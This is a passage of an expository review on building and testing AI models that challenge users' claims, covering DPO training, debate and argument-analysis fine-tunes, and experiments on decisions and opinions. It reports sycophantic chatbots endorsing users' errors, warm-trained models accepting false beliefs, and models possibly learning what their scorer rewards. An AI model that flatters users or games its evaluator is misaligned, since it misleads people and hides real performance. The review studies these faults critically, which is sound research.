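Imitation shows a model good replies but not what makes other replies worse. In preference training, the developer supplies a preferred reply and a rejected one for each message, so the model can learn from the comparison. The older method trains a separate reward model on these pairs, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a reward model.

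DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before this stage, called the reference model. For each reply it takes the log-ratio, which is the logarithm of the reply's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the reference. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(β × (log-ratio of preferred reply − log-ratio of rejected reply))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that the developer chooses. At the start the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.693. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred reply and −1 for the rejected one. The preferred reply has become about 7.4 times as likely as before, and the rejected one about 0.37 times as likely. With β at 0.1, the loss is −log σ(0.3), or about 0.554.

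With a small β, the loss is still high after a change of that size, so training keeps pushing the model away from the reference. Wang and colleagues print the formula without β, which is the same as setting it to 1, and the same log-ratios would then give a loss of only about 0.049. The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Values of −1 for the preferred reply and −4 for the rejected one give the same loss as +2 and −1, even though the preferred reply has become less likely. A falling loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the model produces the preferred kind of reply more often, so developers need to check what it writes.

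For a model trained to challenge claims, the choice of preference pairs matters more than the formula. If the preferred reply always disagrees and the rejected one always flatters, DPO will teach constant disagreement more efficiently than imitation does. In more useful pairs, the preferred reply would object to the main point and the rejected one to a side issue. If the claim is sound, the preferred reply would agree and the rejected one would invent a flaw.

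InspireDebate shows what these stages can achieve. Wang and colleagues trained four open models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, using LoRA and two older graphics cards for two to three hours. After supervised training on GPT-4o's examples, the models debated 510 further topics, and an automatic scoring system called InspireScore picked the winning and losing replies for DPO. It rates emotional appeal, clarity, arrangement and relevance, which the researchers call subjective, and factual accuracy and logical validity, which they call objective. The finished models could also search the web during a debate. The results for Llama 3.1 8B on 100 new topics, on a scale from 0 to 1, separate the contributions:

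| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Subjective | Objective | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.366 | 0.448 | 0.393 |
| DPO only | 0.483 | 0.505 | 0.490 |
| Supervised training only | 0.625 | 0.544 | 0.598 |
| Supervised training and DPO | 0.723 | 0.589 | 0.678 |
| Both, with web search | 0.746 | 0.704 | 0.732 |

Training the model to imitate a stronger one helped more than DPO, and combining the two helped more than either alone. Training improved presentation much more than substance. Web search, which does not change the weights, raised the objective score almost as much as all the training had.

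The models were both trained and evaluated with InspireScore, so part of their improvement may come from learning what InspireScore rewards. Human ratings support most of the improvement, with Llama's overall score rising from 0.383 to 0.737, but they also show that it can be uneven. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, rose from 0.541 to 0.840 on the subjective criteria but only from 0.569 to 0.604 on the objective ones. People arguing with it would find it far more impressive, though its facts and logic had hardly improved. InspireScore may be part of the cause, because its accuracy ratings correlated only weakly with human judgements (0.23, compared with 0.64 for the overall score). Rewarding emotional appeal also pushes the model towards persuasion, which is a different aim from helping its user reason.

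### Rewards that a program can check

A program can check some features of good reasoning without a judge. The philosopher Gregor Betz uses such checks in Argunauts, a project that trains Llama 3.1 8B to analyse arguments. *Argunauts Training Phase III* (Betz, 2025) describes 14 tasks, such as marking the claims in a text, mapping which claims support or attack which, and rewriting an argument as numbered premises and a conclusion. About 40 automatic checks each return right or wrong, with a specific error message.

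The hardest of the basic tasks is closest to what a challenging model needs. The model must translate each premise into formal logic so that a program can test whether the conclusion follows. In one of Betz's examples, the premises are that Super PACs, American campaign groups that can raise unlimited money, are reshaping elections and that they are increasing their donors' power. The conclusion is that wealthy interests are gaining power over the electoral system. This doesn't formally follow from the two premises, so the solution adds a third, that if groups of this kind reshape elections and empower their donors, wealthy interests gain power. The third premise is the unstated warrant, which the model must write down for the argument to pass the validity check.

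Betz trains the model with online DPO, which works as a form of reinforcement learning because the pairs come from the model's own latest answers and the checks decide which is better. An ordinary version would learn nothing when every answer is wrong, as happened on some tasks at first. Betz therefore changes the question after the fact. If the model answers 65 to 8 × 7, that answer becomes the preferred one for the instruction "8 × 7, but mix up the digits", and the correct answer becomes the rejected one. This teaches the model what kind of mistake it made. When all its first answers fail, the model also uses the error messages to write feedback on them, then tries again. The feedback that leads to the best revision becomes a preferred example too.

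The software gives the model more practice on tasks it can't yet do but whose prerequisites it has mastered. The model learned informal reconstruction after about four rounds of training and logical reconstruction after about 20. In 128 rounds, it never learned to produce annotations and logical reconstructions that matched each other.

The model's better test scores didn't carry over well to conversation. Betz gave it a text arguing that school uniforms reduce crime, with figures such as a 34% fall in assaults in one Californian district. The model replied that the text contained no argument to map. After further prompting, it set out an argument for the claim about crime, but it left out the crime figures and used premises about bullying and a sense of belonging. Asked for the missing link, it added that a positive school environment makes a school safer. Betz concludes that the model will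 probably need a final round of ordinary instruction tuning.

The checks can establish that a conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the premises are true or that the argument is worth caring about, and more training won't change that. Betz adds some 40 further scores for qualities such as short labels and faithfulness to the text, but neither the checks nor these scores identify which weakness in a user's argument matters most. A tool for everyday claims would therefore still need human ratings or a judge trained on them.

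### What training adds to a prompt

The published models trained to challenge users provide little evidence that fine-tuning achieves anything a good prompt can't. The main usage example on shabul's model card puts the whole devil's-advocate prompt before the user's premise, so good replies could come from the training, the prompt or the underlying Gemma model.

Favero and colleagues' experiment also leaves open whether training adds anything to a Socratic prompt, because the researchers didn't test an untrained model with that prompt. That is the comparison a developer most needs before paying for training. The trained tutor had the Socratic prompt, while the two main comparison tutors were untrained Llama 2 models with prompts that seem designed to fail. One prompt told the model to answer without helping, and the other asked for meaningless text. An untrained Llama 2 grader scored the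 simulated learner's critical thinking at 0.67 with the Socratic tutor, 0.58 with the unhelpful one and 0.31 with the one that wrote meaningless text. The Socratic tutor also beat an untrained model with no special prompt.

*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) compares prompting with fine-tuning for a related skill, keeping a correct answer when a user argues against it. The researchers asked six models yes-or-no questions about facts, medicine and hate speech, then tried to talk them out of their correct answers over several turns. The prompt told the model to keep correct answers despite persuasive arguments. The fine-tuning used 400 cases in which the model had given in, paired with replies that identified the persuasive tactic and kept the right answer. The table shows the percentage of test cases in which persuasion failed.

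| Model | No remedy | Prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (proprietary) | 60.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1 | 39.2 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1 | 24.5 | 11.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7 | 72.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33.1 | 59.5 | 63.1 |

The prompt did far better than training for both Llama models. Training did better for three others, but only by four to seven points, a small lead with 100 test cases per model. Training was also more sensitive to small changes. When the researchers asked the models to state their confidence with each answer, the fine-tuned Mistral fell from 79.3 to 51.2, while the prompted one fell only from 72.1 to 71.1. These results give little support to the hope that training makes a behaviour more durable than a prompt does, although 400 examples is a small amount of training and the table doesn't include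 results for training and prompting combined.

Prompts can have unexpected effects on how long a model defends a position. Hong and colleagues tested several on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. With the standard line about being a helpful assistant, the model defended its assigned position for an average of 3.25 turns out of five. Telling it to think independently reduced the average to 2.36, and telling it not to be sycophantic reduced it to 2.96. Asking it to reason as a third person called Andrew raised the average to 3.87, and combining this with the instruction against sycophancy raised it to 4.24. A developer should try several prompts before concluding that a model needs training.

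A model meant to challenge users must hold its position and also notice when a user's claim rests on something false. In another part of the test, questions contained false assumptions, which the user then insisted on. Gemma lasted 1.86 turns with the standard prompt and between 1.74 and 2.00 with the others, so no prompt made much difference. Yet the models could often recognize the assumptions as false when asked directly. In cases where a model had let a false assumption pass, Hong and colleagues asked it whether the assumption was true, and it correctly answered no 51% to 75% of the time, depending on the model.

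Training may help most by teaching a model to check a question's assumptions before it answers. The model often has the knowledge to do this but lacks the habit. It could learn the habit from example replies that first state what the question assumes and then whether that is true. A simpler solution is software that sends the model a second, hidden question about the user's assumptions, which requires no change to the weights.

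These tests can also give a bad design a high score. A model trained never to agree would do very well on the debate test, because it would hold its position for all five turns. That is the right behaviour when the user only repeats that they disagree, as in this test. But a useful model should change its mind when given a good reason, so developers need a version of the test in which the user sometimes gives good reasons.

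### Whether training for disagreement could cost accuracy

Training a model to adopt a manner of speaking can also change the content of its answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer tone without changing their meaning. They then fine-tuned four open-weight models and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies. The open-weight models had the same LoRA rank and α as shabul's Gemma.

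The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief along with the question, and to almost 12 when the user mentioned feeling sad. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem. The exception was the smallest model, which dropped 8.6 points on one of the tests.

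Giving models the same warmth instructions in a prompt had similar but smaller and less consistent effects. Prompting also has the advantage that a user who notices the problem can delete the prompt.

A more critical manner doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on "cold" (direct, concise and emotionally neutral) versions of the same replies. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. This shows that fine-tuning doesn't harm accuracy by itself, and that a model can become blunter without becoming less accurate.

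But the cold replies kept the content of the original answers, including agreement where the user was right. A devil's-advocate data set changes the content, with replies that argue one side whether or not it is correct. In the warmth study, accuracy fell even though the rewriting was meant to preserve every fact, so training on deliberately one-sided replies seems at least as risky. The likely damage is the opposite of sycophancy. A contrarian model might dispute that the capital of France is Paris, whereas a warm one too easily accepts that it is London when the user thinks so.

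The usual sycophancy tests can't detect this because they attach only wrong beliefs to the questions, so a contrarian model would do very well on them. A fair test would present each question three times, with no stated belief, with a wrong one and with a right one, and count the errors in each case separately. If errors rise only when the user is right, the training has taught the model to oppose the user. Mixing correct claims into the training examples should reduce the effect. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training warm models on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. Such examples might also reduce the effect, and they would suit a challenging model, which has to contradict people without driving them away.

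### How developers test what they publish

Most published fine-tunes of this kind come with little or no testing. The card for shabul's model has one sample reply and no evaluation. andreiski's *dialectic-8b*, a version of Qwen3-8B for a debate project, has instructions for converting it for Apple computers but no description of the training data, method or results.

*DevilsAdvocate-8B*, by the developer theprint, is another version of Qwen3-8B, trained with LoRA at rank 128 for two passes through a data set called Advocate-9.4k. It is meant for conversation, brainstorming and feedback on projects. One usage example on the model card has only the usual "helpful assistant" prompt, so the new behaviour is presumably meant to come from the weights.

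The card also reports four scores, each based on 20 questions. The model got 14 right in school computer science, 11 in school mathematics, 14 in arithmetic word problems and 3 in science. With so few questions, a score of 14 could reflect a true accuracy anywhere from about 48% to 85%. Ibrahim and colleagues used 500 questions for most of their tests, which narrows the range to about four points either way. The science score is lower than the five out of 20 expected from guessing among four options. That could be bad luck, a fault in how the software read the answers, or damage from the training. The card has no scores for the original Qwen, so readers can't tell which.

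Even with thousands of questions, these scores would only show whether the model could still do schoolwork, not whether its objections are good or how they affect readers.

A hobbyist can run a more informative test by comparing the original model and the fine-tuned one, each with and without the challenging prompt. Each of these four versions gets the same few hundred claims of the kind users bring, about half of them sound, and the tester records how often it objects to the sound claims and to the faulty ones. Someone who knows the subject should then read a sample of the objections without knowing which version wrote them. If the original model with a good prompt does as well as the fine-tuned one, the developer can publish the prompt instead of the model.

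## Effects on decisions and reasoning

The main experiments on whether people decide or reason better after an AI challenges them all used prompted proprietary models. Their results therefore concern the effects of a model's challenging behaviour, and don't show what fine-tuning an open-weight model would add. Some researchers checked whether people got the right answer, while others counted ideas or asked people how well they had thought. Self-reports are poor evidence here because, in several of the experiments, people who did better rated themselves no higher, and in one they rated themselves lower.

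### The trouble with human devil's advocates

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared three kinds of devil's advocate with a person who really disagreed with the majority. The others didn't know what the first advocate believed, knew that the second agreed with them and was playing a part, and knew that the third believed the position the experimenter had asked her to argue. Real dissent led to more and better solutions than any of the advocates did. Charlan Nemeth, the psychologist who led the work, writes in *how to make the best decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) that most people would have expected the third advocate to have the same effect as a real dissenter. In an earlier study, a devil's advocate had mostly prompted people to think of further support for the view they already held.

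*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why human devil's advocates often disappoint. People argue less persuasively for a position they don't believe, and they worry that the group will reject them for arguing it. A language model seems well suited to the role because it can argue fluently for almost anything and has no friendships to lose.

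However, this may solve only part of the problem. Nemeth's sincere advocate believed her case and still did worse than a real dissenter. Perhaps people discount an objection when they know that someone asked for it. If so, they would discount a model's objections too.

Assigned dissent can still be useful. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Some groups used a devil's advocate, and others used dialectical inquiry, in which people debate two plans that rest on opposing assumptions. The devil's-advocate groups produced better assumptions but took longer to write their plans. Because every group used one of the two methods, the results don't show whether either is better than an ordinary discussion.

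### AI challenges to groups

Chiang and colleagues asked 350 people in 120 small groups to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants first made their own predictions, then saw the prediction of RiskComp, a simple statistical model, discussed the case by text chat and voted. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with relatively few previous offences out of RiskComp's training data. The model was right about only 37.5% of such defendants in the test, compared with 62.5% of the others, so groups needed to work out when to ignore it.

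The researchers prompted GPT-3.5-turbo to act as the challenger in one of four ways. It objected either to RiskComp's prediction or to the view most of the group had started with. In each case, it either posted three short criticisms at the start or took part throughout, replying when someone defended the position it was meant to attack. A fifth set of groups had no challenger.

Only the version that argued against RiskComp throughout the discussion raised accuracy significantly. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, which for right-or-wrong decisions is at most about seven percentage points. It was barely significant (p = 0.047), and with four versions to compare, one such result could easily be due to chance.

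The challenger also did not clearly help groups where they most needed it. No version significantly reduced how often groups followed RiskComp's wrong predictions, and most of the gain came from the kinds of defendants RiskComp had been trained to assess. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5 might have done better with information about the gap in RiskComp's training data. It had only RiskComp's prediction, so it could say that the prediction might be wrong but had little basis for identifying when.

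These groups made the most accurate decisions, but their members rated their own performance lower than people in any other condition did. They also found their teammates' information less useful than people in groups without a challenger did. The researchers suspect that constant argument made the discussions uncomfortable. A developer relying on these ratings would have rejected the only version that seemed to work.

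In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger improvement with a newer model and a different task. They gave 138 groups of three strangers a hidden-profile task, in which people can find the right answer only by pooling what they know. Each group had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. All three members saw the same four ratings of each candidate, and each member also saw two that the others could not. Each person's information pointed to a different candidate.

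In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 monitored the chat. After each new message, it scored how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or play devil's advocate, and it intervened if the highest score was above 70 out of 100. As devil's advocate, it suggested an alternative when people seemed to be agreeing too soon. It had no access to the candidates' ratings, which would have revealed the answer. It wrote to everyone in some groups and to each member privately in others.

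Without GPT-5, all three members chose the best candidate in 15 of 46 groups (33%). With it, they did so in 26 of 46 (57%), whether its messages were public or private. This is a big effect for a facilitator that had no information about the candidates. But nearly everyone who had the facilitator received a summary, and most also received a devil's-advocate message, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the devil's-advocate messages.

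The scoring makes it even harder to tell whether challenging the group caused the improvement. A group succeeded only if all its members voted for the best candidate, and groups with GPT-5 were much more likely to vote unanimously. They also sent nearly 60% more messages expressing agreement. Part of the improvement may therefore come from helping people agree, which is almost the opposite of what a devil's advocate is meant to do. There was also some sign that these groups used information better. When GPT-5 wrote to the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without it.

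### AI challenges to individuals

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, measured what happens when a chatbot agrees with users who are wrong. In their study, 24 relative beginners in machine learning each tried to repair two faulty programs, one with a sycophantic chatbot and the other with a less sycophantic one. The researchers scored the repairs on a scale where 0% meant performing as well as the faulty program and 100% as well as a fully repaired one. Students averaged 49% with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one (p = 0.003). Yet 71% noticed no difference between the chatbots, and students rated both about equally helpful.

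Both chatbots were GPT-4.1. A separate model with access to the solutions inferred each student's misconceptions and passed them on to the chatbot. The researchers told one chatbot to be sycophantic and gave no extra instructions to the other, which usually corrected the misconceptions without being asked.

The result is strong evidence that agreeing with beginners' mistakes harms their work, but weaker evidence that a model that challenges users would help them. The chatbot that corrected people had indirect help from an answer key, which a tool for everyday decisions won't have. It was also compared with a chatbot instructed to agree, and an ordinary chatbot might have done nearly as well as the one that corrected people.

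Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni (2023), in *Thinking Assistants*, asked 80 people to decide whether professional success or work-life balance mattered more for the next five years of their lives. One group wrote down their thoughts on their own. The others talked to a version of OpenAI's o1-mini that only asked questions, only gave advice, or combined questions with relevant information. For example, the combined version explained that knowing what you would give up can clarify your priorities, then asked, "What aspects of your life are non-negotiable for you?"

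Two raters, who didn't know which condition they were reading, counted the reasons and decision strategies in each conversation. People who had the combined version gave significantly more than those in each of the other groups, although they didn't rate their own thinking any higher. Some people found the question-only version hard to answer or thought it was unproductive, which fits the earlier point that a model needs some knowledge of the subject to ask a good critical question. The raters didn't judge the decisions themselves, so the higher counts don't show that people made better ones.

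Design problems also have no single right answer. Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, asked 45 design students to improve a city website where residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, a third of the students just reviewed their work. Another third followed written steps for thinking about conflicts between the people the site would affect. The rest received eight objections in two rounds from GPT-4.1, written in an adversarial tone from those people's points of view. One student proposed merging duplicate reports automatically and received the objection that residents might feel their efforts were worth less. The student then changed the plan so that later reporters' names would be added to the existing report.

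Students who worked with the AI edited an average of 1.9 ideas, compared with 0.5 for those who only reviewed their work. Students given the written steps edited 1.6, which was not significantly different from the AI group. The steps were adapted from the AI's own prompt, so giving students the instructions worked about as well on this measure as having a model carry them out. The two groups also reported reconsidering their ideas equally. Nobody independently rated the designs, so the edits may or may not have improved them.

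### The conditions that seem to matter

Chiang's experiment provides weak evidence that people benefit more from a challenge to an AI's advice than from a challenge to their own opinion. Across the four versions, groups were slightly more accurate when the challenger argued against RiskComp than when it argued against the majority, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.064). The researchers suggest that challenging the majority made people less confident and less willing to talk. This would be a problem for a personal tool, which mostly challenges its user's own views. However, Bo's students did better when the chatbot corrected their own beliefs. The quality of the objection may therefore matter more than its target, since Bo's chatbot had reliable information about the students' mistakes, whereas GPT-3.5 had to object to the majority whether or not the majority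 was right.

There is less reason to think users need to be able to reply. In Chiang's experiment, people preferred the challengers that took part in the discussion, but these did not improve accuracy significantly more than the ones that posted only at the start. Han and Martelaro's written steps were not interactive, yet they led to nearly as many edits as the AI did. Replying is obviously useful when an objection rests on a misunderstanding, but none of these experiments tested that separately.

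Hearing both sides of a question may improve people's judgment more than hearing one. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft. Some then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a proprietary model, defended opposite statements. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Others heard from a single copy, which defended the true statement in some cases and the false one in others. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

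A model that argues only against its user is like the single advocate. When the user is right, a persuasive objection can lead them away from the truth. Presenting the best cases for and against the user's claim side by side might reduce this danger. However, the comparison between debates and a single advocate is less decisive than it looks. People who read debates started ten points lower, so they had more room to improve, and they finished only nine points higher. Judging from the percentages, the groups had about 92 and 80 people, so a final gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

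All the measured gains in accuracy came from tasks with a checkable answer, such as whether a defendant reoffended, which candidate had the most top ratings, or whether a repaired program worked better. For career choices and website designs, researchers have shown only that people produce more reasons or make more changes. A challenge may still help with such decisions, but nobody has measured whether they turn out better, which would usually require asking people months later or having experts judge the results.

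Being able to check an answer also helps users reject bad objections. Bo's students could run their program again after each change and see whether it had improved. Someone deciding whether to leave a job can't do this, so a plausible but wrong objection is more likely to mislead them.

In most of these experiments, people also committed to an answer or a draft before they were challenged. Chiang's participants made a prediction, Córdova's chose a candidate, and Han and Martelaro's finished a draft. Bo's students wrote down what they thought was wrong with the program. In pilot tests, students who simply asked the chatbot to find the errors revealed so little of their own thinking that the chatbot's two versions behaved alike, since a model can't correct a belief that its user hasn't expressed. But because everyone in those experiments committed first, the results can't show how much that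 step helped.

### Whether the tool does the user's thinking

The most serious objection to a model that challenges its users is that it may do the thinking that would otherwise improve their judgement. People who look for weaknesses in their own plan have to remember the evidence, imagine how things could go wrong and decide which problems matter. If a model gives them a list of weaknesses, they may only skim it.

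In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes investors who, after choosing a stock, spend several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong, then answer questions about what they wrote. Nemeth thinks this stimulates their own thinking in a way that ten minutes of devil's advocacy does not. A model could produce the same pages in a minute, but the investors would miss most of the thinking that comes from writing them.

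People are also poor at checking reasoning that a model has written. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 24 professionals GPT-5's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions and asked whether each answer was correct. In seven of the answers, the researchers had changed the conclusion but left the steps before it intact, so readers could have noticed that it didn't follow. Readers caught an estimated 54% of these errors in medium-length answers, 31% in long ones and 25% in short ones. With only seven wrong answers, the differences between lengths may reflect which questions were harder. But the low rates suggest that many users would also miss a faulty objection.

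*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) is the best test of the objection, although its chatbot was an ordinary GPT-4o assistant with no instructions to challenge users. The 393 participants imagined that they were on a city council, and that a company that had polluted the water was offering to help clean it up if the city dropped its lawsuits. They read seven documents of varying reliability and wrote an essay on whether to accept the offer. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use the chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

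Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements about their reliability, and lost points for invented material, repetition and writing errors. The one-sidedness score was the difference between the numbers of arguments for and against the offer. Afterwards, participants summarised as many of the seven documents as they could remember.

| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | One-sidedness, 30 minutes | Documents recalled, 30 minutes |
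|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 3.79 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 3.34 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.42 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 4.41 | 2.99 |

People who had the chatbot from the start wrote the best essays when given 10 minutes, but the order reversed with 30 minutes, when those who began alone did better. The reversal was highly significant, but the individual differences between the essay scores at 30 minutes were not, so the harm from early access is less certain than the reversal.

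The arguments people found for themselves help explain the reversal. Zhi and colleagues counted the arguments that the chatbot hadn't mentioned to the participant. The longer time added about two of these per essay among people who began without the chatbot, but 0.3 or fewer among those who had it from the start. People in the second group seem to have settled on what the chatbot gave them and stopped looking for more. This supports the objection, at least when people have enough time to think.

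The most encouraging evidence for a model that challenges users comes from the people who had the chatbot for the last 10 of their 30 minutes. They made as many arguments as those who never had it, but their essays were significantly less one-sided. Eight of the 48 had argued only against the offer before the chatbot became available, then added an average of 2.2 arguments in favour that also appeared in its answers. One of them had already decided and asked it for the pros and cons to strengthen the essay.

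A user can therefore do their own thinking first and still get help with what they have missed. This only works if they have enough time, though. When people had 10 minutes in total, late access to the model produced the worst essays. It is also impossible to tell from the essays whether people had properly considered the arguments they added or just included them for balance.

de Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation*, propose a similar order for people who are preparing for a group discussion. They should first form their ideas alone. A model then helps them express and support those ideas, and finally it asks probing questions and raises likely counterarguments. It should "provoke and prepare" but leave the verdict to people, because users who defer to its judgement may stop examining the arguments themselves.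 The researchers haven't tested the proposal. It draws on the theory that people reason best in disagreement, when each looks for evidence for their own side and checks the other side's arguments.

The late-access results support the first step. Bo's experiment raises doubts about the second, in which the model would lightly affirm the user's reasoning before criticising it. In a group, other people may catch an error that the model has helped someone defend, but someone who uses the tool alone has only the final step to catch it.

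The evidence on withholding a verdict is mixed. Friedman's readers accepted many wrong conclusions, which is a good reason for a model not to offer a verdict. Córdova also found a large improvement with a facilitator that couldn't have given one. But Bo's students benefited from a chatbot that told them when they were wrong. If a model has good evidence that a claim is false, asking a question instead of saying so seems to help nobody. Withholding a verdict therefore makes most sense for questions of value and for predictions about the user's own life, where the model's judgment is unlikely to be better than the user's.

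Another reply to the objection is that the model can ask for reasoning instead of supplying it. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) tested several ways of helping 85 participants understand a concept and solve a logic puzzle. People who used a standard chatbot felt that they understood a lot but learned the least, while those who received guided hints learned the most. The paper also cites an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which people became better at spotting flawed reasoning when an AI framed its explanations as questions. A model could ask a user what would make their plan fail, wait for an answer, and then add what the user had overlooked.

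The user and the model can also switch roles. In *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans* (2026), students wrote counterarguments to an AI's arguments. Their writing showed logical reasoning, which the researchers treat as a key part of critical thinking. The result is modest, since people can use logic in an exercise without getting better at it. But this version leaves the objecting to the user, and an open-weight model could easily provide the arguments to attack.

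### Whether the skill lasts

None of these experiments shows that people reason better after they stop using the AI. The researchers mostly measured performance while people had the AI or immediately afterwards, on the same problem. Zhi's experiment came closest to testing this, with a group that had the chatbot for 10 minutes and then worked alone for 20. That group did no better than people who had the chatbot throughout, and their essays scored lower on average than those of people who never had it. But this was a single session with an ordinary assistant, so we can infer little from it about weeks of practice with a model that asks good questions.

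Carro and colleagues tested whether the benefit of a debate about supersonic aircraft carried over to a different question about them. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was far from statistically significant. Even a clear gain would have shown that people had learned about the aircraft, not that they had become better at weighing arguments.

Córdova and colleagues warn that groups may instead get used to the facilitator and become worse at organising their own discussions. To find out, researchers could give some people a model that challenges them for several weeks, have others write their own counterarguments, and leave a third group alone. All three groups would then work on new problems without AI, first straight away and again a few months later.

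## Effects on opinions and certainty, and who keeps using such a tool

Many of the claims people would bring to a model that challenges them are opinions that can't be scored against a known answer, such as whether a country needs stricter gun laws. Researchers usually measure the extremity of such opinions, meaning how far they lie from the middle of a scale, and how certain people are of them. Both can fall without the person getting closer to the truth. For example, someone who goes from strong to lukewarm support for a policy that works has become less extreme but also less accurate.

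Losing certainty is an improvement only for people who were too certain. Suppose a user is 90% sure of each of 100 claims, and a model's objections bring this down to 70%. One standard score is the average squared gap between the user's confidence and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one), so lower is better. If 60 of the claims are true, the score improves from 0.33 to 0.25. If 90 are true, the user was right to be 90% sure, and the score worsens from 0.09 to 0.13. An experiment that measured only certainty would find the same 20-point drop in both cases.

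As with decisions, nearly all the human evidence comes from proprietary models that researchers prompted to behave in a certain way.

### Chatbots that agree or disagree about politics

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people in total for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, and rated both again. The researchers prompted the chatbot to affirm the person's view in one group, and to question that view and open the person up to other perspectives in another. A third group discussed gun control with GPT-4o without a special prompt, and a control group talked to it about owning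 cats and dogs.

The sycophantic chatbot made opinions 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, according to results quoted in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025). The disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group, so the sycophantic chatbot's flattery can't explain that difference. GPT-4o without a special prompt didn't significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to.

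The disagreeable chatbot's effect on certainty is less clear. The paper's abstract reports a decrease, but neither Iyer nor Hedrih gives its size or compares it with the control group. These shifts are also small, and the researchers measured them just after one brief conversation.

The second experiment extended the test to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, with GPT-5 as the chatbot. The third, with 1,183 people and three different models, separated the effect of giving facts from the effect of validation. Some chatbots gave facts supporting their side of the issue, while others only validated or disagreed. The sycophantic chatbot left people with more extreme views than the disagreeable one did only when the chatbots gave facts, but people's enjoyment depended on validation.

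This suggests that a developer could keep the friendly manner people enjoy and change only which facts the model presents. Rathje and colleagues don't seem to have tested that combination, since their chatbots either agreed or disagreed throughout. Such a model may also be hard to train. In experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, among the few to use fine-tuned models, training models to sound warm made them more likely to accept a user's false belief.

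People saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. They seem to judge bias partly by whether an answer matches their own view, so complaints of bias are weak evidence that a challenging model is unfair. But the complaints may have been partly justified, because a chatbot meant to question one view will tend to present the other side's facts. The sycophantic chatbot also presented a selection of facts, but the people who talked to it didn't notice.

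### Selective agreement and selective opposition

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains why selected evidence can mislead even a perfectly rational person. Its example is a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. In the paper's version, the rule is that all three numbers are even. Many people guess something narrower, such as even numbers that rise by two.

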